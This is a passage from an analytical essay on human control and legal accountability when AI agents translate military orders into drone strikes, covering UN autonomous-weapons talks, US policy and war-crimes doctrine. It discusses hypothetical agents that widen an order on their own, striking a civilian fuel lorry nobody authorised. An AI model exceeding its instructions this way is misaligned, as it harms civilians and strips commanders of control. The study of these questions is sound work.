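- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects because of their role.

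Whether an agent tracks a reason depends on what it would do if things were different. An agent that attacks every lorry will sometimes hit one that is supplying tanks, but it isn't responding to that reason, since it would have attacked an empty lorry too. To track the reason, it has to spare the lorry when the reason is absent.

Tracing requires only one person who is in a position to understand the system, and that person can be an engineer. Actual understanding isn't required, so a commander who never read the manual can't use ignorance as an excuse. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if the person who gave the order understood very little about it. Defenders of literal execution want responsibility to stay with the order-giver, but this makes the reasons account a poor guide to whether it does.

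### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition depends heavily on which reasons count as "relevant". Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio addressed this in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), using the example of cars that can switch between a human driver and an autopilot. They ranked reasons by how closely they connect to what the car does at a given moment. A driver's intention to brake now is proximal, the plan to get home is more distal, and society's interest in safe roads is more distal still. These reasons come from different people, including the driver, designers and lawmakers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argued that a car can be under meaningful control by responding to distal reasons even when nobody is at the wheel.

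At the bridge, the words "stop all military vehicles" express something close to a proximal intention. The purpose of preventing resupply is further up the scale, and the reasons for protecting ambulances and civilians are further still. Those reasons belong to the states that made the law and, arguably, to everyone it protects. A literal agent responds closely to the commander's proximal intention. An agent that infers intent is meant to respond to the commander's purpose as well, but it may be no better at responding to the law.

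The scale shows where reasons conflict, but not which should prevail. A general's wish for a quick victory is more distal than a captain's decision to hold fire, but that does not make it the better reason. The reasons are easy to rank in the ambulance case because the commander has no authority to override the law's protection of medical vehicles. The lorry case is harder because the commander wanted no fuel to reach the enemy but had also limited the order to military vehicles, perhaps deliberately. If the limit was deliberate, the agent ignored one of the commander's reasons to serve another.

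### Both strikes under the two conditions

The results depend on what the lorry was carrying and what people could have known.

| Event at the bridge | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Literal agent destroys the ambulance | Fails, because neither the purpose of the order nor the protection of ambulances affects the strike | Passes if the commander or the author of the definition could have known that it covered ambulances |
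| Literal agent lets through a lorry carrying fuel for tanks | Fails with respect to the purpose, but passes if the commander meant to spare civilian vehicles | Passes on the same terms |
| Intent-inferring agent destroys a lorry carrying fuel for tanks | Passes if the agent would have spared a lorry on other business | Fails if nobody could have understood how the agent would come to include lorries |
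| Intent-inferring agent destroys a lorry carrying fuel for a hospital | Fails, because the reason to spare the lorry had no effect | Fails on the same terms |

The two accounts disagree most sharply about the ambulance strike. On Horowitz and Scharre's account, if the commander knew the agent's definition, they were in control and made a mistake. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the system was not under meaningful control, because it would have struck the ambulance regardless of what anyone had reason to want. The commander may still be to blame on the reasons account, because a person can be responsible for sending out a weapon that cannot respond to an obvious reason for restraint.

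The intent-inferring agent does better on tracking in the case its designers had in mind, where it lets the ambulance pass and stops the tanks' fuel. Its weakness is tracing, especially if a stored observation of another tanker led it to attack and nobody knew that stored observations could widen an order. But tracing requires only an understanding of possible effects, so it might be enough if the commander's training had included a plain warning that the agent might attack civilian vehicles it connected with the enemy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how detailed the understanding must be. The more detail the condition requires, the more often an agent that infers intent will fail it.

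### Inferring a reason and responding to it

One objection to the favourable verdict on tracking is that an agent inferring the commander's purpose acts on a guess about a reason, which differs from responding to the reason itself. Suppose the commander learns at 0500 that a relief convoy will use the bridge and no longer wants to stop fuel. Enemy jamming keeps this update from the agent, which continues to act on the purpose it inferred at midnight. The agent may also have got the purpose wrong from the start. If it concluded that the commander wanted to deny fuel to everyone in the area, for instance, it would be acting on a reason that no human had.

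One reply is that a lieutenant out of radio contact will also act on last night's purpose, so if acting on an outdated purpose rules out tracking, mission command fails the tracking condition too. The account requires the behaviour of the whole system, including its human members, to vary with people's reasons. Because the reasons belong to people, the machine doesn't have to understand them as a person does.

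An army can test this objection. Testers could keep an order's wording the same but change its purpose from preventing resupply to capturing vehicles for intelligence, and the agent should stop destroying the vehicles. They could rephrase the order without changing its purpose, and the agent should choose the same targets. They could also leave the order alone and add evidence that the fuel is for a hospital, to see whether the agent's targets change. If its targets change with the phrasing but not with the evidence, the agent is responding to the order's wording rather than its purpose, even if it can describe the commander's intent well.

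The reply refutes the claim that inference can never count as responding, but it doesn't show that any existing agent meets the standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for responsiveness that people can demonstrate and verify. If an agent has handled orders like those used in testing well, that is only limited evidence of how it will handle an order given in a hurry on unfamiliar ground.

### Whether the UN definition covers an agent that only gives orders

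Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text*, uses the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" where campaigners use "meaningful human control".

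The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still applies if an operator has set the target's parameters.

An AI agent that interprets orders and assigns tasks to drones has no warhead, so it cannot meet this definition alone, but it can be part of a combination that does. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, illustrates the integration requirement in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) with a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the station is not part of the weapon. By that reasoning, the agent is part of the weapon if the drones need its instructions to find and attack targets.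 If it only makes suggestions to crews who choose their own targets, it is not part of the weapon, and the whole arrangement falls outside the definition because people intervene before each attack.

Software that only translates an order is a borderline case. If the drones cannot begin until the software fills in the class of target, it seems as necessary to the attack as a launcher is to a missile. A company could then promise that its model only translates orders and still be supplying part of an autonomous weapon.

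The version that the Group adopted on the night of 4 September 2026 refers to weapons and components "operating together" instead of a "functionally integrated" combination. It covers any such combination "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly results without a human operator intervening. The Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new wording means the same thing. Sari doubts it, because sensors and software can operate together with a weapon much more loosely than integration suggests, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, "capable" could bring in a component merely because it might feed into an attack, and states might then have to review it as they review weapons. On that reading, an orchestrator would very probably be covered.

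The Chair also put some understandings on record before the adoption. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system decides what to attack. A system still meets the definition when personnel set the category. "All military vehicles crossing the bridge" is a category, so the definition would cover both the literal agent and the intent-inferring agent, together with their drones. An order to attack six tanks that the commander had been watching since midnight might fall outside it. The definition therefore depends on how much the order leaves to the machine, whether the machine executes the order literally or infers its intent.

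### Effects that someone can anticipate

The December draft prohibits using a weapon system if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law requires. It also asks states to ensure that those responsible for using a system can adequately anticipate and control its effects. The means it lists include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

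These clauses are close to the informed-decision account, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, made the connection explicit when delegates debated them. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Singapore added that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. It also objected to a proposal that people remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout a system's operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to act.

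A literal agent with a known target definition, one bridge and a fixed end time fits these clauses well. An intent-inferring agent may also fit, depending on the limits placed on it. If the commander restricts it to one road and three strikes, the worst result is limited even if the agent can choose any vehicle on that road. But "whatever is supplying the enemy" barely limits the type of target, because almost any vehicle might qualify.

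The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a stricter rule, which would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, and can change back, like a civilian bus in the paper's example that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. A fuel lorry is at most a military objective by use or purpose, so this rule would forbid an autonomous strike on it even if the agent had understood the commander's intent perfectly. The agent could therefore use the purpose of an order to rule out vehicles as targets, but hardly ever to add them.

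### When an interpretation changes the mission

Under the clause most relevant to intent inference, states should ensure that mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning in real time. A literal agent complies almost by definition. Whether an agent that adds the fuel lorry complies depends on what counts as a parameter. The agent has changed the parameter if it is "military vehicles", but not if it is "prevent resupply", because the agent has only found another way to achieve that.

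Both readings have some merit. An order that includes a purpose does authorise more than an order without one, and mission command would make little sense otherwise. But if a purpose counts as a parameter, the clause restricts very little, since an agent could change its targets, methods and timing without modifying a parameter. The draft's own list of limits begins with the types of targets, which suggests that the clause should keep the type of target fixed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session by Bonnie Docherty, supports this reading by describing the clause as an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters.

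Turkey read the clause more permissively. In a statement for the record on 4 September, it said it understood the clause not to rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had previously authorised. A commander who approved "all vehicles carrying fuel" in a back-brief would have authorised the strike on the lorry under either reading. If the commander had only stated the purpose, that would probably satisfy Turkey's reading but not Human Rights Watch's.

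The draft also says that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The same sentence makes states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible "for their decisions" about these weapons. This rules out blaming the agent but doesn't settle who is responsible for the interpretation it added, because no individual decided on that interpretation. The commander decided to send the agent, the developer decided how to train it, and the rule would hold each of them responsible only for that decision.

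### What survived in September

The text changed a good deal in the final week of drafting. The Group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus, and the report contains elements for a possible instrument rather than binding rules.

| December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition of a covered weapon | Kept, in the broader wording |
| Prohibition where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Still in the August draft as paragraph 32, which Turkey listed among the "must" provisions on the evening of adoption |
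| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Kept as a requirement of "control and human judgement" |
| Mission parameters | Still in paragraph 36(d) on the evening of adoption |
| Responsibility and accountability | Measures on both kept |
| Restraint in manufacturing, acquiring or transferring unlawful systems | Removed |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |

Israel supported the change in word order because it thought people could easily read the single phrase "human judgement and control" as meaning ongoing human control over the system's operation. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. The ICRC considered the measures in paragraph 36 a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, while Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

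The mission-parameters clause still depends on a matter of degree. A second transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the Chair introduced a revised draft on 3 September and told delegates it now used "material" throughout, because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. A change from military vehicles to civilian lorries would seem material in any ordinary sense, and so would a change from "disable" to "destroy", at least for the crew.

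Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and attributes the weakening of the text to states including Russia and the United States. Those references had supported both accounts of control. Dropping predictability makes it harder to insist that the commander foresee effects, and dropping explainability and traceability makes it harder to insist that anyone understand how the agent got from the order to the strike.

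Part of the tracing condition remains in the adopted report. When In den Bosch presented the report to the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, he described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He had explained earlier that actual understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text requires only that understanding be possible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept a person who is in a position to understand. Even this weaker requirement could be hard to meet for an agent that infers intent.

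### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, could have turned these elements into a mandate for treaty negotiations. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, which is a majority, but any one party can block a decision.

The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, The Next Web, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites the Guardian's report that the conference asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

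Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened overnight. Supporters of a treaty first gave up a "framework protocol" for a protocol, then settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both were gone because Russia had objected. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the outcome, while The Next Web's report names Russia.

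No new treaty defines how much control a commander at the bridge must keep over an interpreting agent. Existing humanitarian law still applies, and beyond it each country follows its own policy.

### Commander and operator intentions in American policy

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. In May 2026, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani still treated the 2023 revision as current in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, and Sari (2026) cited the same version in a working paper on target selection.

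The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A system must also complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other operational constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version applied this requirement only to the timeframe, and the 2023 revision added the area and the other constraints.

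The directive's rule combines elements of both designs. It requires the agent to act as the commander and operator intend, which the agent may have to infer, but the fallback is to stop or ask, as a literal agent would. At 0604, with a supply column approaching the bridge, an agent working from the order's purpose might judge that the commander would want it to continue. Under the directive, the agent's makers would have to show that continuing was consistent with the commander's intentions about time, and a stated limit of 0600 is strong evidence against that. The directive is less helpful on the fuel lorry, because the rule covers constraints on an engagement, and these include the type of target only if "operational constraints" includes limits on what the system may attack.

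The directive doesn't define intention or rank the commander's intentions against the operator's when they conflict. It is also an internal policy, so an officer who ignores it may face consequences within the department, but compliance doesn't prove that a strike was lawful or that nobody deserves blame for it.

### Responsibility with or without control

American delegates argue that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters most, in distinguishing civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and taking precautions. They think a fixed standard of control would suit some weapons badly and could put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Mako and Al-Thani illustrate the case for flexibility by comparing a defensive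 counter-drone system, which may need little human input in the moment, with a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area for a target) used in a crowded city.

The US delegation's statement *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) describes machines as "not intervening moral agents" and says that people do not escape responsibility for their decisions by using a weapon with autonomous functions. It warns that treating machines like people could wrongly suggest that their users are less responsible. On this view, neither letting an agent infer the commander's intent nor a badly chosen definition reduces the commander's responsibility for using the agent.

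Human Rights Watch wants binding rules that require humans to exercise both judgement and control, limit what these weapons may attack and where, and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It regarded the September text as an adequate basis for negotiations despite the deletions. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a treaty, argues that responsibility and accountability are possible only if people have meaningful control, and that users' functional understanding of a system is a key part of that control. Panama made a related legal point in September, that human control is necessary to determine who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime.

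The dispute about wording reflects a disagreement about whether responsibility depends on control. The United States holds that people remain responsible whatever weapon they choose, and that a commander who knows this will choose carefully. The campaigners hold that people can be responsible only when they control and understand what they are using. The United States is right that choosing a more opaque agent should not give a commander an excuse. But the 2020 statement asserts only responsibility for the decision to use an agent, which is less than responsibility for everything the agent then does.

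An American official and Human Rights Watch would both blame a commander who knew that the agent might widen an order and still sent it without restrictions. They would differ if the army never disclosed how the agent uses stored observations. The official could still point to the decisions of those who designed and approved the agent, and expect an inquiry to examine them. Human Rights Watch would want a rule that prevented such an agent from choosing its own targets.

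## What the law must prove against the person who gave the order

An inquiry can blame a commander for careless delegation, but a prosecutor has to prove every element of a particular crime, including what the commander intended or knew. Defenders of literal execution expect the order's wording to help prove this. Gap theorists expect the proof to fail when the agent interprets the order itself, while defenders of the delegation view look for proof in the commander's decision to use the agent. The law supports the gap theorists on intent, but it often also protects commanders whose agents execute orders literally.

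A prosecutor could charge the commander at the bridge with ordering or committing a crime, or with failing to control subordinates who committed one. Another state could bring a claim against the commander's state. Governments wrote these rules for armies in which people carried out the orders. Two trials from the Vietnam War show how criminal law handled a disputed order when both officers could stand trial.

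### What Captain Medina said and what Lieutenant Calley heard

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of Charlie Company killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. The evening before, their commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had told them to expect an enemy battalion, burn the houses and kill the livestock. Some soldiers remembered an order to kill everyone in the village. Medina testified that when someone asked about women and children, he told the men not to kill them and to use common sense, but said they could shoot back at anyone who attacked them with a weapon.

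Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, said he had understood that everyone still in the village was an enemy and that his orders were to kill them. He also said Medina had told him by radio to get rid of a group of villagers who were slowing the platoon down, which Medina denied.

In March 1971, a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. The military jury could convict him without deciding whose account was true. The judge instructed the jurors that an order to kill unresisting people in the soldiers' custody would have been unlawful. Obedience could excuse Calley only if he didn't know the order was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense and understanding wouldn't have known it either. The court sentenced him to life, but the army cut the sentence twice and released him on parole in 1974.

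The jury acquitted Medina that September. Prosecutors had mainly argued that he knew his men were killing civilians and failed to stop them. Medina said he had found out too late. The judge told the jury that convicting him on this ground required actual knowledge of the killings, and that being near the village was not enough.

The dispute over what the order meant did not excuse Calley, because a lieutenant has his own duty to recognise a plainly unlawful order. If an AI agent had taken Calley's place, only Medina could have stood trial, and the prosecution would still have needed to prove what he knew. An agent's log would preserve the exact words of the order, which nobody could recover from Medina's briefing, but it would not show what the commander meant by them or expected the agent to do.

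My Lai differs from the bridge because Calley's victims were visibly unarmed and under guard. A lieutenant who destroyed a fuel lorry because he honestly thought it was supplying tanks would have a much better defence than Calley.

### Whether anyone can order a machine to commit a crime

Article 25(3)(b) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a person liable if they order, solicit or induce a crime that then occurs or is attempted. Judges have treated ordering as requiring a human recipient. The trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, required that the accused "instructed another person" from a position of authority and that a crime resulted. That authority can be informal or temporary, according to an appeal ruling in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the body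 that took over the work of the UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and forbids them to extend them by analogy. A commander who directly instructs an AI agent therefore probably doesn't "order" a crime in the statute's sense, because the agent isn't a person. Article 25(3)(a) also covers committing a crime "through another person", but an agent doesn't count as a person there either.

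This wouldn't help a commander who told an agent to massacre prisoners, because the commander would have committed the crime as an individual, with the agent as the weapon. The rule on ordering becomes relevant again if the commander instructs a human operator, who then enters the order into the agent.

To prove that the commander committed the crime directly, the prosecution must first show that the attack was the commander's act. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reports that Paola Gaeta, a specialist in international criminal law, thinks it unclear whether an unlawful attack caused by the failure of an AI-enabled system counts as an act of its user or commander.

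The difficulty is smaller for the ambulance, because the commander told the agent to stop all military vehicles and the agent applied its stored definition of that term. For the lorry, the prosecution has to argue that launching the drones amounted to attacking a vehicle nobody had mentioned. A court might accept this, because whoever releases a weapon that finds its own target is normally the attacker. But Bo found that no one had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

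### Why an unexpected reading defeats intent

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule applies. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events", and knows of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) notes that the ICC's appeal judges have interpreted the test for future events as requiring virtual certainty.

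The commander at the bridge wanted to prevent resupply but had not thought of this lorry. The commander neither meant to have it attacked nor was virtually certain that the agent would attack it. The purpose of the order can't establish the required intent, because stopping enemy supplies is a lawful aim and the crime consists of intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects.

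The same rule can protect the commander in the ambulance case, which is a problem for defenders of literal execution. The order's wording covered the ambulance, but article 30 concerns what the commander intended and knew. A commander who forgot about ambulances did not intend to attack one. Knowing the stored definition, but not that an ambulance was coming, would amount only to knowing of a risk.

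A literal design helps the prosecution when, for example, the commander knew that ambulances crossed the bridge every hour on their way to a field hospital and that the agent's definition included them. The attack was then virtually certain, and the commander could not plausibly claim to have expected the agent to make an exception.

In the lorry case, a back-brief would make the strike a human decision but not necessarily a crime, which is less than its supporters might hope for. Suppose the agent had proposed attacking "all vehicles carrying fuel, including civilian ones", and the commander had agreed. The commander would then have intended the attack, but might honestly have believed that the fuel was for tanks. Under article 32, that mistake of fact would exclude criminal responsibility if it negated the mental element of the crime.

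The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that such results are nothing new. A soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no war crime, so autonomous weapons are a concern only if they create a larger gap than human soldiers do. Bo accepts that a gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She argues that armies can use the word "mistake" to hide failures throughout the targeting process, and that human and machine errors are too closely linked to count separately.

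Heller is right that a court might acquit a lieutenant who made the same mistake about the lorry, but it could first question him about what he believed.

### How much risk a commander may accept

Commanders rarely know for certain that an order will lead to a crime, so courts have had to decide how much risk is enough to prove intent. The leading case is that of Tihomir Blaškić, who commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia when soldiers attacked Muslim villages in 1993. His trial judges held that a person who gives an order knowing it risks crimes, and accepting that risk, has the required intent.

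In 2004, the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) rejected this standard. They reasoned that it would make any commander who issued an order criminally responsible, "because there is always a possibility that violations could occur". They compared several national laws. The American Model Penal Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Australia's High Court had held that an accused who intended neither death nor serious injury could be convicted of murder only if they knew that death or serious injury was probable. German courts asked whether the accused saw the result as possible and not remote, and had at least come to terms with it.

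In the case against Tihomir Blaškić, the judges required that the person who gave the order had "awareness of the substantial likelihood that a crime will be committed" in carrying it out. Giving the order with that awareness counts as accepting the crime. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić* records that the judges acquitted him of numerous charges, including many over crimes in the area of Ahmići, where soldiers had massacred villagers.

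This standard can cover acts that an order never mentioned. ICTY's *Alleged Errors Concerning the Appellant’s Responsibility for Crimes*, a part of the judgment, applies it to two villages where the trial judges seem to have found only that Blaškić took a risk by issuing orders to the troops involved. An agent that adds a lorry to its targets raises a similar problem, except that the agent, unlike Blaškić's troops, can't commit a crime itself.

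The judges did not say what percentage counts as substantial. Suppose testing shows that an agent attacks a protected vehicle on one mission in 50. A 2% risk hardly seems substantial for a single night at the bridge. But if headquarters orders 50 such missions and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack is about 64%. The officer who signs the general order might meet the standard even if the captain at the bridge does not. To convict that officer, a court would have to treat the series as one order and still find a human who had committed the underlying crime.

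To convict someone of ordering a crime, the ICC requires prosecutors to prove more than the Yugoslavia tribunal did. According to the Case Matrix Network, the person who gave the order must at least have been aware that the crimes would follow in the ordinary course of events. The Yugoslavia tribunal's standard may still influence national courts, which try most soldiers.

### Whether recklessness would be enough

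Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires proof that certain attacks on civilians were committed "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary interprets as including recklessness. The Rome Statute excludes recklessness, as Bo (2022) explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Lawyers disagree about whether the Statute also excludes *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) treats the ICC's judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga as confirming that it does.

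Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) that the crime of attacking civilians should cover some kinds of risk-taking, to better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians. But she concluded that most cases would not meet even this lower standard, because working with AI changes what people perceive and understand when they make decisions.

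Her conclusion applies to the bridge case, since a person can be reckless only about a risk they have noticed. The table shows roughly what a prosecutor would have to prove about the commander under each standard, assuming the attack counts as the commander's act.

| Standard | Literal agent destroys the ambulance | Intent-inferring agent destroys the hospital's fuel lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wanted to hit a protected ambulance | Wanted to hit a lorry known to be civilian |
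| Virtual certainty | Knew that the definition covered ambulances and that one would cross | Knew that the agent would add civilian lorries and that one would cross |
| Substantial likelihood | Knew the definition and that ambulances often used the bridge | Knew from tests that the agent often hit civilian lorries |
| Recklessness | Thought of ambulances and unreasonably ran the risk | Knew that the agent might widen the order and unreasonably let it act without asking |
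| Negligence | Should have read the definition | Should have learned that the agent could widen orders |

If the army never disclosed that stored observations could widen an order, the commander in the lorry case doesn't meet even the lowest standard.

The prosecution might have more success with what the commander did after giving the order. Suppose the video link was working, and the commander saw a drone turn towards a civilian lorry and had 40 seconds to call it off. By then, the commander knew how the agent had interpreted the order and did not intervene. Bo expects prosecutions to shift towards such failures to supervise.

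The law on omissions is uneven, however. Bo explains that Additional Protocol I obliges states to suppress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no general rule equating omissions with acts, and its drafters deleted a proposed one. Neither treaty makes it a crime merely to neglect precautions, such as verifying a target. Responsibility for an omission also requires that the person could have acted, so it would be hard to convict a commander whose link to the drones had failed.

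### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Superior responsibility applies to commanders who didn't order a crime but failed to prevent or punish one. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control, and article 86 keeps superiors responsible if they had information about a subordinate's breach and did not take feasible steps against it. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if three further conditions hold:

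- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer them for investigation.
- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

"Should have known" is a lower standard than any that applies to ordering. Medina's judge required actual knowledge, and the ICTY required that information available to the superior would have put them on notice. If an agent counted as part of a commander's forces, article 28 might cover a commander who skipped the training on how the agent interprets orders.

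Some scholars would apply the doctrine of command responsibility to autonomous weapons. Spadaro reports that Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias think a commander's control of such a weapon "resembles and replicates" control of soldiers. A commander can withdraw the weapon, change its operation, and limit its targets, area and time. They also think the weapon need only carry out the outward act of a crime, since a superior can remain liable when a subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Peter Margulies and others would instead adapt the doctrine to cover machines.

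Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about all their weapons, and nobody considers a missile a subordinate. The ICC's signs of effective control include the power to promote or discipline people and to begin investigations, which make sense only for human beings. She also thinks the subordinate must have committed a complete crime, including its mental element. A machine can never form a guilty mind, so its case differs from an excuse, which is an exception for a person who could ordinarily be guilty.

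She also argues that a commander lacks effective control in the legal sense because the commander can't punish a machine or send it to court. This argument is less persuasive, because preventing and punishing crimes are separate duties, and a commander who can switch an agent off can prevent an attack. But her point about the missing crime is enough to defeat the analogy under present law.

An agent that infers intent resembles a subordinate more than an agent that executes orders literally does, because the commander gives it a purpose and relies on its discretion. But it has no legal duties and can't commit a crime, so article 28 still doesn't cover it.

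The doctrine still applies to the people who operate, program or develop an agent. If an operator knowingly used the agent to attack civilians, a superior who knew and did nothing could be liable. If the operator did not expect the lorry strike, there was no crime for the superior to prevent.

A second strike would be different because, as Spadaro notes, a first malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice. The superior may then have to stop using the system until someone reprograms it. Chris Jenks, a law professor, makes a similar point in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. He imagines a commander who keeps sending a human pilot and an AI-enabled aircraft on missions after each has mistaken a school for a command post. Jenks argues that the commander becomes criminally liable once further violations are reasonably foreseeable and the commander could intervene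 but does not.

This gives armies a strong reason to investigate the first strike, but it doesn't guarantee a conviction for the second. An operator who knows that the agent may hit another civilian lorry is still far from virtually certain that it will. Under the Rome Statute, the operator might therefore lack the necessary intent again, and the superior would then have no crime to answer for.

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, is more confident in the existing rules. She asks whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, used it lawfully and as intended, and fulfilled a commander's duties if something went wrong. If not, and a war crime follows, she considers the commander liable. These are sensible questions for judging a delegation, but a careless commander may still escape conviction because a strike that nobody intended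 may not be a war crime. West accepts that no one is criminally liable when an unforeseeable failure involves no human fault, and she relies on state responsibility in those cases.

### When the state answers for its agent

A state can be responsible for a wrongful act without anyone being guilty of a crime. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in articles published in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Armed forces are organs of the state, so what a soldier does on duty counts as the state's conduct. Under article 7, this is true even if the soldier exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions. If a lieutenant was ordered to stop only military vehicles and destroyed a civilian lorry, his state would be as responsible as if it had instructed him to do so.

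Article 7 also seems to make the agent's interpretation irrelevant, but it applies to an "organ, person or entity", and software is not obviously any of these. A claimant therefore has to connect the strike to people. The simplest way is to treat the agent as equipment. The commander is part of a state organ and used the agent in an official capacity, so the strike is the state's conduct. The claimant would need to show that the state's forces put the agent into operation and that the strike resulted from their use of it rather than, for instance, from an enemy taking control. It would make no difference whether the agent followed the order's wording or its purpose.

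Comparing the agent to a private contractor treats equipment that the armed forces use as someone they hired, which is the same flaw as calling a weapon a subordinate. A government might still prefer the comparison, because an agent's departure from its instructions could then affect whether the state is responsible. Article 8 makes a state responsible for outsiders who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives such people lawful instructions doesn't generally assume the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully, although it may still be responsible if it had effective control.

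The claimant must also show that the strike broke a rule. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is not civilian. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches the ban on attacking civilians. If it doesn't, the agent's design helps to show whether the army took feasible care. An army that defined "military vehicles" without excluding ambulances would struggle to show that it had. In the lorry case, a tribunal would have to examine how the army tested the agent with civilian traffic and why it let the agent add targets.

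That evidence may not exist. After a mission under jamming, it can be impossible to verify what a drone saw or targeted (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). A state can also be responsible even if it has not accepted any court's authority to hear the claim, and the lorry driver's family will usually depend on their own government to pursue it.

### Paying for deaths that nobody intended

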